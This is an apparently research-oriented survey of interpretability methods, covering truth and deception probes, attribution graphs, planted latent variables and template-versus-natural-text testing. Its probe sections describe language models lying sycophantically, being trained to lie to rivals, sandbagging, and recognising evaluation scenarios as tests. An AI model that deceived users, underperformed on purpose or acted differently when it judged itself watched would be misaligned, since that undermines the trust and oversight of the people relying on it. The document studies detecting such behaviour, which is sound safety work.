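There is some reason to expect a truth direction to be useful in natural text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that if true statements tend to occur together, and false ones do too, a model can predict the next statement better by representing whether the earlier ones were true. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. It first memorized individual facts and later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones. Experiments on pretrained models are consistent with this account, but those models could have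 developed the direction in other ways.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Most later studies report transfer as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a truth probe, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If two true statements score 5 and 2, and two false ones score 3 and 1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

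AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks statements, so it requires no cutoff between "true" and "false". Using the probe to classify new text does require a cutoff, and one that works on templates may not work there.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer among five kinds of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
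| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the claims for the first four kinds, along with varied false versions. For the ethical kind, the team adapted an existing collection of short descriptions of actions. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. They also transferred well to the other kinds. For example, training on definitional claims gave an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims.

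Two other datasets involve lying. In the first, the model answers a science question, then sees it again with a note from a supposed expert who prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, the team counts it as a sycophantic lie. In the second, which the team calls expectation-inverted lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the team labels the true ones as lies.

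Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. In the reverse direction, a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional claims. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on plain statements, well below chance.

All five kinds of truth are short claims, and four of them appear in the same conversation, where the user asks for a fact, so the successful transfer is mostly from one subject to another. The probes failed when the situation changed, as it constantly does in natural text.

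Another possible explanation for the sycophancy result is that some of the answers counted as lies may not be lies. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in the subject may have changed its estimate of the right answer, in which case a truth probe should not flag the new answer as false. Llama switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, mostly when it had been less confident. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the model had been fairly confident or right at first, but the model could still have been persuaded in those cases.

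### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may be a mixture of truth and something else. Suppose a model represents two properties of statements about cities. The first, t, is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second, a, is +1 when the city and country are closely associated and −1 when they aren't. In simple affirmative statements, t and a are always equal, so a probe trained on these could learn the score t + 2a.

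| Statement | t | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Vietnam | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Vietnam | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The probe's AUROC is 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones, although t separates true from false perfectly in both. Training on both kinds removes the problem, because association no longer predicts truth. Marks and Tegmark give this explanation for why their probes transferred better after training on statements and their opposites.

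The score of 0.28 may have a similar cause. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the true statements are the lies. A probe that learned to recognize those lies partly by detecting true statements would mistake true statements for lies in other datasets. The low score is thus some evidence that the probe found a direction related to literal truth, with its sign reversed.

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. One direction from this kind of joint training was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on a set of insider-trading scenarios. So some directions work across the domains, even though probes trained on one domain often miss them. The team concludes that a model has many truth directions, ranging from those that work almost everywhere to those that work in only one domain.

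The joint probe was trained on both kinds of lie, so its success doesn't show that it would recognize a kind it hadn't seen. Its direction also can't represent literal truth alone, since it has to classify a false claim as dishonest in one dataset and honest in another. It may represent something closer to whether a statement is what the user asked for. Or it may combine several narrower directions, much as a circuit found on a mixture of tasks can combine separate circuits. Ying and colleagues consider this last explanation because steering a smaller Llama model along the general direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most of the domain-specific directions made it slightly better.

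Comparing the directions themselves can also be misleading. The usual measure of whether two directions are alike, cosine similarity, was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Activations in this model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them, so two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without it affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues correct for this with a version that takes the variation into account:

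similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations on the test data. This version accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the usual one. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test examples, so it is unsurprising that it predicts AUROC well when one of the probes was trained on that kind of example. Still, the result shows that nearly perpendicular probes aren't necessarily evidence of separate representations.

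#### A probe that ranks everything backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) constructed a case where the ambiguity is complete. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but reverse for a rival. After reinforcement learning on this game, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time.

A probe trained to read the secret value from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, at the model's last layer. The true value and the answer the model should give are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so training only on conversations with allies can't determine which of them the probe reads. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the true value was still readable. But the prompt states that value, so the second probe may just be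 reading a copy of it. It also had about twice as many training examples.

In another experiment, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 wordings of the game's instructions. Probes retrained on the ally conversations for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations. A fixed probe, trained once on another wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Perfect accuracy on new examples from a template is therefore not enough to predict how well a probe will work outside it.

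### From simple facts to lies in context

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained probes on simple facts and tested them on ten richer datasets. The probes detect dishonesty rather than falsehood. For each fact, Gemma-2-9B reads the beginning of a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" twice, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe has to tell which instruction the model was given. The team left out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

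The test sets contain Gemma's responses to scenarios that give it a reason or an instruction to lie. One group comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it has said when not under pressure. The team compared a probe trained with the default instructions from earlier work with the best of 16 probes for specific types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

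| Test set | Default probe (AUROC) | Best specific probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (explicit instructions to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Probes trained directly on each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a probe could almost always distinguish honest from deceptive responses. The default probe did best on scenarios that included instructions to lie, as its training data did.

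In one MASK scenario, the model is a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. This is similar to the expectation-inverted dataset, where being honest also conflicts with doing what is expected.

The table favors the specific probes because the team picked the best one for each test set after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe using half of a test set, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. So the specific probes' advantage is partly real, but their exact scores are probably too high.

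The team also trained 2,000 probes to find out which training choices mattered. The facts came from 12 sets that covered different subjects and sentence structures. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of fact set for only 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

The facts have a small effect partly because of the method. The probe is given the same kind of text under both instructions, so the facts provide little information about the right label. A probe for literal truth might depend more on the subject. The team also measured these percentages on only 150 responses from three of the ten test sets. Even so, the result shows a risk in testing templates by changing only their facts. A researcher who replaced whales with historical dates and got the same result might conclude that the probe was general, and miss a weakness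 related to something the new facts left unchanged.

### Changes of style

Natural text also differs from templates in style, even when the content is similar. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed under eight changes of style. After training on text in varied styles, their average AUROCs were between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from their training data.

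The recovery suggests that the original probes had learned features of one style, and that the models represented deception in a way that let other probes detect it across styles. It also makes transfer to natural text look more achievable, since nobody could train a probe on every style people write in. Kumar varied style in a controlled way, but a real conversation may differ from the training data in style, subject and purpose at once.

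Kumar also found that a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used at least five dimensions recovered the signal. So looking for one direction that works everywhere may be the wrong approach, even if the information is always present.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reaches a similar conclusion by dividing a model's activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Probes put a lot of weight on components that seem to represent surface features of the training text. A language model then rated how likely each component was to transfer, based on the examples at its two extremes. On reports about insider trading, using only the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the best available choice of components, but on sandbagging it closed only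 25%.

### How realistic the test prompts are

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether probes trained on simple data generalize to realistic settings. According to Natarajan and colleagues, its AUROCs on insider trading and sandbagging were above 0.96. Their own probe, with the same default instructions, scored only 0.518 on sandbagging in Gemma-2-9B, so success in one study may not carry over to another. A model can also treat a scenario as a test even when researchers find it realistic.

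Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe to measure this in Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model in various ways whether it was being tested, and subtracted its average activation at the answer "no" from that at "yes". They then applied this direction to four sets of deception prompts of the kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used. The probe classified these proportions as tests:

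| Prompts | Classified as tests |
|---|---|
| AI Liar | 37% |
| Roleplaying | 81% |
| Sandbagging | 94% |
| Insider Trading | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI Liar did better because its prompts are short and describe situations closer to real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, applies the same general approach to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

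The percentages depend on an imperfect probe. On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, its AUROC was 0.816, so in nearly one in five pairs it would score the deployment prompt as more test-like than the test prompt. It did better than classifiers based on length (0.584) or special characters (0.598), but it may still partly detect formatting, and it tended to mistake real users' math questions for tests, perhaps because they resemble benchmark questions. Steering the model along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the accuracy the model lost when told to underperform, so there is little evidence that this direction affected the model's behavior in that setting.

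Even if the probe mostly detects formatting, the result weakens the claim that deception probes work in realistic settings. A probe that transfers from statements about whales to a scenario about insider trading may have transferred between two kinds of recognizably artificial text. Nobody has shown that deception probes rely on both texts being artificial. AI Liar would be good for testing this because it contains many prompts that register as tests and many that don't. If a deception probe did much worse on those that don't, its high scores elsewhere would be weak evidence that it works on ordinary conversations.

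Replacing constructed prompts with natural text would introduce a different problem, because the wording can affect whether a model seems to know a fact. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) tested older models such as BERT on facts with a word missing. "Probing" here means asking a model questions, not reading its activations. On one set of facts, BERT-large ranked the right answer first 72% of the time in sentences from Wikipedia, compared with 30% in templates about the same facts. BERT-large did best in both formats, but some lower-ranked models changed places. For example, RoBERTa-base ranked twelfth of 16 on natural sentences from another set but seventh on the matching templates.

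Natural sentences often contain extra clues, such as a person's nationality or profession. BERT's training data also included Wikipedia and may have contained some of these sentences. A truth probe could therefore score higher on natural text only because the model predicts the facts there with more confidence. To compare the two formats fairly, researchers would first have to check that the model can distinguish true claims from false ones in both.

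## Testing one mechanism across prompts of increasing naturalness

It is fairly easy to check whether a model can do a task on natural text. Finding out how the model does it is much harder, because the usual interventions rely on properties that templates have and natural text lacks. Consider this invented message to a house guest:

> Tom had the spare key all weekend, but he's off to Leeds, so he said he'd leave it with Priya. If she's out, try her sister, who has the code for the gate.

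Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model works out who has the key. The experiment would take minutes to set up with a template like "Tom has the map. Priya has the key", but nearly every part of it would be difficult with the message.

### Why natural text resists causal tests

The person with the key is always the fifth word in the template, so token positions line up across prompts. In the message, "Priya" is the twentieth word, and in the next message the name might be the third.

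Automated circuit searches usually avoid this problem by adding up each connection's importance over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) showed in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that a connection can look unimportant in this total if it favors the right answer at one word and the wrong answer at another, because the two scores cancel. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel changed 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with about 4% when only the sample of prompts changed.

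To solve this, they label stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another count as the same position, the subject. A language model can write and apply these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-designed labels. However, the labeled stretches have to come in the same order in every example, so the method can handle a longer message but not one that mentions Priya before the key.

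It is also unclear who has the key. Tom said he would leave it with Priya, but he may have forgotten and taken it to Leeds. Whoever writes a template decides what is true, but here somebody has to read the message and choose a label. If the label is "Priya", a model that represents "probably Priya" may be marked wrong even though its representation is more accurate than the label.

Next, the researcher needs a second message that differs only in who has the key. Changing "Priya" to "Ahmed" is a one-word edit, but then the "she" in "If she's out" refers to nobody. The model's output might change because the text has become odd rather than because someone else has the key. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) addresses this with a program that edits the text while keeping it fluent and similar to the model's usual input. In this message, a fluent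 edit would also have to change "she's" and "her", so the two versions would no longer be a minimal pair.

As with Jane's letter, the answer doesn't have to be one particular word. A model asked who has the key could reasonably begin with "Priya", "She", "Probably" or "Tom".

Finally, several clues point to Priya. Her name appears last in the message, Tom planned to give her the key, and she is the person the guest should visit. If the researcher disrupts the model's use of one clue, the others may still produce the same answer. A good template keeps only one of these clues, which makes it easier to interpret but less like the message.

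### Text that is partly natural and partly controlled

Researchers have mostly dealt with these obstacles by making text that is natural in some respects and controlled in others. Some edit a template or a real sentence, as in the earlier studies of rewritten stories, padded lists and Wikipedia openings. Others control how the text is produced, by asking a model for stories with chosen characteristics, influencing a model while it writes, or generating sentences from an artificial grammar.

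| Approach | What stays under control | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting known facts as stories | Who has or does what | Open questions, large casts, a writer's own purposes |
| Adding filler | The facts and their order | Competing facts, since filler gives the model nothing to track |
| Pairing real sentences by hand | The one feature that differs | Variety, since the sentences have to suit the edit |
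| Requesting stories with labels | The topic, theme and style requested | Certainty that the story matches its labels |
| Planting a hidden variable | Its exact value at every token | Any connection between the variable and the events described |
| Generating from a grammar | The probability of every sentence | Much of the meaning, and links between sentences |

Labeled stories seem to be an easy way to get text with a known hidden state. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate about two million simple English stories, requesting a topic, theme, style and narrative feature for each. They wanted more variety than in TinyStories, an earlier collection in which 59% of the stories contain the phrase "once upon a time".

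Finke and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini read 200 of the stories and pick the original labels from a list. It recovered the topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. All four are better than chance, and they regard them as lower bounds on the quality of the labels. Probes on most of the small models they trained on these stories did better than GPT-4o-mini, so the text contains more information about the labels than GPT-4o-mini recovered. Still, if a probe for style fails on a story, it is hard to tell whether the problem is the probe, the model or the story.

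### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

A researcher who influences a model while it writes can know the hidden state at every token. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, did this with Gemma-2-2B and a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of directions, each active on certain kinds of text. Adding one of these directions to the activations while the model writes, which is a form of steering, makes some words slightly more likely.

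Jerpelea chose eight directions, out of about 16,000, that are nearly perpendicular, don't tend to be active together in natural text, and have meanings that are hard to guess. Gemma generated 400,000 passages of 256 tokens each, with exactly one of the eight directions steering it at every token after the opening words.

The order of the eight directions follows a rule that places them in a ring. After each token, the current direction stays active with 95% probability and otherwise switches to one of its two neighbors, so each lasts about 20 tokens on average. The hidden variable is the current position on the ring. A program drew the whole sequence of directions for a passage before Gemma began writing it. Nothing about English connects the third direction with the fourth more than with the seventh, so if a model trained on this text arranges the directions in a ring, it must have learned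 that from the planted rule.

The text looks ordinary only at a glance. One sample about a video game attributes a remark to a writer called "L3 urea".

#### The right probabilities

The active direction leaves only faint traces in the text, so even a perfect reader would often be unsure which one it is. Jerpelea therefore calculated what an ideal observer would believe after each word, if that observer knew the switching rule and how every direction changes Gemma's word choices:

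bₜ(j) ∝ Pⱼ(xₜ) × Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) Tᵢⱼ

bₜ(j) is the probability that direction j was active at token t, and Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from direction i to direction j. The sum adjusts the previous probabilities for a possible switch between directions. Pⱼ(xₜ) is the probability that Gemma would write the word xₜ after the preceding text with direction j active. Suppose only the second and third directions remain possible, and they are equally likely. If the next word is twice as probable under the third as under the second, the observer gives the third a probability of 2/3.

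This calculation is exact only if the next word depends on nothing but the visible text and the current direction. Gemma normally reuses stored activations from earlier tokens, which would be affected by earlier steering, so Jerpelea had it recompute them without steering before every new token. With all this information, the ideal observer's best guess is right 76.2% of the time.

#### What the small model learned

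Jerpelea next trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the 102 million tokens of steered text. This model never had access to Gemma or to the labels. Jerpelea then fitted a linear probe on 4,000 new passages to predict the ideal observer's eight probabilities from the model's activations, and tested it on another 1,000.

At the best layer, the probe predicted the observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. Its top choice was the active direction 57.7% of the time, about three quarters of the observer's rate and far above the 12.5% expected by chance. So the small model encodes a good deal of information about a variable that nobody labeled for it and that readers would probably never notice.

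Two control models help show where this information comes from. The first was trained on text that Gemma wrote without steering. The probe recovered little of the observer's beliefs from this model, though it still guessed the direction better than chance, presumably because the eight directions also occur in ordinary text. The second was trained on text with the same eight directions, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven. On passages that follow the ring, the probe for this second model had an R² of 0.41, and its top choice was right 52% of the time.

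Most of the first model's success therefore doesn't depend on knowing the ring. Any model that has learned to recognize the eight directions can identify the current one after enough words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to knowledge of which switches are possible. A further test supports this, since the two models scored nearly the same before the first switch in a passage, when knowing the ring doesn't help even the ideal observer.

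#### Whether the model learned the ring

A model could track the current direction without representing how the eight directions are related. To test whether the small model represents these relations, Jerpelea averaged its activations separately for each direction and plotted the eight averages in two dimensions. They formed a ring, with the directions in the correct order.

This result was misleading. Just after a switch, the activations may still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbor on the ring. Each average then shifts toward its neighbors, so a ring appears even if the model has learned nothing about the order. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the plot.

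A ring could still be present in some other plane, so Jerpelea fitted a circular pattern directly:

μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

where μᵢ is the average for direction i, and u and v are the two directions that define the plane. The pattern explained 38% of the variation among the eight points. There are 2,520 different ways to arrange eight items in a ring, and the true order fitted better than all the others. In both control models it ranked near the middle.

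The effect is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is modest. Eight points can differ in seven dimensions, and the pattern uses two of them, so an arbitrary order would explain 2/7 of the variation (about 29%) on average. Jerpelea suggests that the ring is faint because the variable matters little for predicting words and because the eight directions also have relationships in ordinary language.

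#### What a planted variable can stand in for

This design solves two of the problems with the message about the key. The researcher knows the true state at every token and can score the model against a full set of probabilities instead of a single answer word. The design also provides a standard for how uncertain the model should be, which hand-labeled text almost never does.

But a planted variable is a poor substitute for a fact such as who has the key. It slightly influences word choice regardless of topic, but no sentence states it and it causes none of the events in the passage. The small model also learned only from this text, so the study shows that training can produce such a representation, but not that existing models have one for any variable in English. Jerpelea used only one type of ring, one set of directions and one writing model.

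Jerpelea also acknowledges that the evidence about the ring is correlational, because the study includes no causal tests. The set-up would suit such a test well, because the ideal observer's calculation gives the right next-word probabilities for any belief about the hidden state. A researcher could shift the small model's activations so that they represent the fourth direction instead of the third, and check whether its predictions change by the calculated amount.

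### Training on artificial grammars

Another way to know the structure behind a text is to generate it from explicit rules. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) derived a grammar of 2.5 million rules, each with a probability, from 500,000 sentences in books. They used it to generate 7.5 million sentences for training small models. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate how well the best possible model would do.

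They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. The lowest achievable perplexity on the grammar's sentences was 183.1, and a small model with the design of GPT-2 reached 192.8. When the same kind of model was trained on the original sentences from books, it reached 115.0 on that text. Real sentences are evidently much more predictable because they contain cues that the grammar doesn't capture. For instance, a simple grammar can specify that "dog" is a noun and "bark" is a verb without making "bark" more likely after "dog" than after "cat". Jumelet and Zuidema's more detailed grammar recovers only some of these associations. It also generates each sentence separately, so it can't produce a story in which somebody passes on a key.

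*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) compares training on artificial text with training on natural text. In one artificial language, each token depends only on the few before it. In another, a grammar builds documents out of sections and sentences, and each document has its own preferred vocabulary. The model trained on the second language developed induction heads, much as OLMo-1B did on natural text. It also showed the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one. The model trained on the first language developed neither.

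Their explanation is directly relevant to the message about the key. They argue that when several parts of a text are evidence for the same hidden fact, training tends to produce separate components that each use a different part. Removing one component then has little effect, because the rest still support the same prediction. The compensation was stronger in the model trained on the grammar than in OLMo-1B, so the comparison doesn't show that redundancy increases with naturalness. But the explanation does give a reason to expect a lot of redundancy in natural text, so an ablation that changes nothing there is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component.

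### Methods that need no matched pair

Some methods start from a single passage, so they avoid the problem of editing it. The best known comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a model to one particular word.

To build one, the team first trains a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. The substitute consists of millions of units called features, only a few of which are active at any token, and many of which respond to something a person can recognize, such as being inside an acronym. For the passage under study, the team then fixes the model's attention patterns at the values they had on that passage and adds correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With everything else fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

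effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

The effects on a feature add up to its total input, so the team can trace a word back through the features that led to it. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model finishes the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to features that promote "DAG". Removing the least important parts of a graph typically shrinks it to about a tenth of its size and loses about 20% of what it explains.

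A researcher could apply this to the message about the key without writing a second version. But Ameisen and colleagues describe several limits, the most serious of which is that a graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Their example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but omits the crucial step of finding the word after the previous "Aunt". For the message, a graph might similarly trace the prediction "Priya" back to an earlier "Priya" without showing how the model connected her with the key.

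The features also leave part of the model's computation unexplained. Without corrections, the substitute matched an 18-layer test model's top prediction on about half of a varied set of prompts. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was a correction term, so the team could not trace why the model refused. Informal messages full of typos might be similarly hard to trace.

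Matched pairs of prompts are also useful when an explanation depends on features being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. A graph includes only active features, so it omits the suppressed ones. The team found them by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin", and expects such pairs to be important in many future analyses.

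Templates are also hard to compare with natural text because two graphs may have few features in common even when the model does the same thing in both. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. The team handles this by grouping related features by hand, which requires a judgment about what counts as the same.

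An attribution graph is also only a hypothesis about the original model until somebody tests it with an intervention. When the team ablated features in the original model, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. This is good support for the method in general, but any single path could still be wrong.

Later work has reduced the problem with attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, using pairs of interacting features. The ACC++ method of Franco and colleagues traces what caused a head to attend where it did. Neuronpedia has published work by researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, that replicates and extends attribution graphs.

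#### Comparing two versions of a model on one text

A researcher can also keep the text fixed and change the model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Six models were available both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On average, this training made their answers worse at distinguishing the two kinds of text, although probes could separate them well.

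To find out where the change occurred, Laubrock copied activations between versions of the same model running on the same prompt, so every position lined up and the text did not need editing. In the two models with versions from each stage of training, activations copied from the middle layers onward transferred the change if they came from the words after the text, such as the question, but not if they came from the text itself.

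This intervention uses natural text in the case of the newspaper articles, but students wrote the chat messages for the study. To Laubrock's knowledge, the articles had never been available in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them. But the comparison can reveal only what the training changed. If both versions identified who has the key in the same way, copying activations between them would not reveal how they did it.

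### Sampling text as researchers sample people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik objected to experiments that vary one factor and hold the rest constant, because they break up combinations of cues that occur together in ordinary life. In what he called representative design, an experimenter samples situations from people's surroundings, as they would sample people from a population. In a 1944 study, a student went about her normal days and, at irregular intervals, estimated the size of whatever she was looking at.

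Templates are a clear case of what Brunswik criticized, because they separate cues that can occur together in ordinary writing. For example, the person who receives something may also be the last person named, the next to speak and the one the paragraph is about.

A representative test would draw passages at random from a defined population of texts, such as one newspaper's local stories from a single year. The 80 Wikipedia openings in the agreement study don't meet this standard, because they all begin with "The" and the subject. Random passages would include questions, quoted speech and subjects in the middle of long sentences, in proportion to how often people write them.

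The disadvantage of representative sampling is that when all the cues agree, it is hard to tell which one matters. Brunswik's lens model separates how informative each cue is from how much a person uses it, but psychologists can infer a person's use of cues only from their judgments. As Laubrock points out, researchers can examine a language model's use of cues directly. They can leave a passage as its author wrote it and change only the model's representation of one cue. Representative sampling therefore works better with language models than with people.

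### From templates to natural text in small steps

Testing a mechanism on random passages can show whether it matters in natural text. If it doesn't, the test reveals little about why, because a news story differs from a template in many ways, including length, vocabulary, number of people and use of pronouns. Graded naturalism therefore tests one hypothesis on a series of inputs that runs from templates to natural text, changing few properties at each step.

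Jumelet and Zuidema suggest a similar test for training data, noting that their approach would allow "a gradual increase of the complexity" of the text. They also call for research on which differences between artificial and natural text determine whether findings carry over. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* applies a similar idea to prompts, using variants that differ in complexity, syntax or subject matter. It compares variants that differ in complexity only with each other, and does the same for syntax and subject matter.

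Its results for Qwen2.5-7B on lists show the benefit. Each variant concerns a different item, from the first to the eighth. Circuits for neighboring positions had Jaccard indexes of 0.60 to 0.76, but the index for the first and eighth was only 0.41, and transfer weakened with distance in much the same way. The intermediate positions suggest a gradual change, whereas a researcher who had compared only the first and eighth might have concluded that the model has two separate mechanisms.

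#### An illustration with binding

The hypothetical experiment below takes one hypothesis through five steps. The hypothesis, from Feng and colleagues' work on binding, is that a model finds who has the key by matching binding vectors, so exchanging Tom's and Priya's vectors should make it answer as if they had exchanged their belongings. This swap takes place within a single passage, so it doesn't require a matched pair.

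| Step | Text | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Tom has the map. Priya has the key." | – |
| 2 | The same facts in varied sentences, such as "The map is with Tom, and Priya kept the key" | Wording and word order |
| 3 | A story that a language model writes from the same facts | Pronouns, added detail, facts the reader has to infer |
| 4 | Published passages in which two people have different things, each with a hand-edited version where the things have changed hands | A writer's own purposes, bystanders, length |
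| 5 | Unedited passages drawn at random from a defined source, such as a year of local news | No selection of passages that suit the method |

At each step, the researcher first asks the model who has each object and keeps the passages where it answers both questions correctly. At step 4, the answers should also change in the hand-edited version. If they don't, the model may be relying on something other than what the passage says about the objects, such as which person seems more likely to own a key.

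The researcher then repeats the original intervention, swapping the binding vectors within the subspace found at step 1 without adjusting it to the new text. In stories and published passages, the swap must cover every mention of the two people, including pronouns. The researcher also swaps within a random subspace of the same size to measure how often answers change for unrelated reasons.

For the last check, the researcher refits the intervention by finding a new binding subspace, with the same number of dimensions as the old one, on half of the new passages. The researcher then tests it on the other half.

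| Correct answers | Old swap | Refitted swap | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Uninformative | Uninformative | The model can't do the task on this text, or the question is unclear |
| Most | Works | Works | The same procedure, in the same directions |
| Most | Fails | Works | The same procedure, in different directions |
| Most | Fails | Fails | A different procedure, or a swap at the wrong words |
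| Most | Works partly | Works partly | Several mechanisms contribute, or different passages use different ones |

If only the refitted swap works, the explanation found on templates is still right, but a probe trained on templates would be unreliable. Prakash and colleagues found something similar when they compared their restaurant stories with BigToM.

If both swaps fail, the researcher can copy the full activations at the same words from the hand-edited version of the passage. If the answer then changes, those words contain the relevant information, but the model doesn't store it the way the hypothesis predicts. If the answer doesn't change, the information the model uses is probably at other words, such as the verb in "left it with Priya".

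If a swap succeeds only partly, for example by reversing the answer in half of the passages, the researcher should check how far the probabilities shift in each one. If they shift about halfway in every passage, a second mechanism is probably contributing throughout. If the answer reverses completely in some passages and the probabilities hardly change in others, the researcher should look for a difference between the two groups, such as the number of people, and test it on new passages.

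Suppose the old swap reverses 95% of answers at step 2 but only 40% at step 3. Step 3 introduces several changes, so the researcher would undo them one at a time, first replacing each pronoun with a name, then stating the facts that readers had to infer. If the old swap reverses 90% of answers after the pronouns are replaced, pronouns account for most of the failure. Someone who had gone straight from step 1 to step 5 would have seen only that the swap failed.

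A subspace refitted to new passages may simply contain the answer, in which case swapping within it would push the model toward "Tom" whatever the question. Asking about both objects guards against this, because after a real exchange of binding vectors the model should name Tom for the key and Priya for the map.

Even at step 5, the question at the end is still a template, and it may cause the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't. In some passages, the writer's next word is the name of the person who has the object, so the researcher can leave out the question and measure how the swap affects the model's prediction of that name. If the swap changes answers to questions but not these predictions, the model may use binding vectors mainly when asked who has what, and rely on other clues to predict the name in ordinary text.
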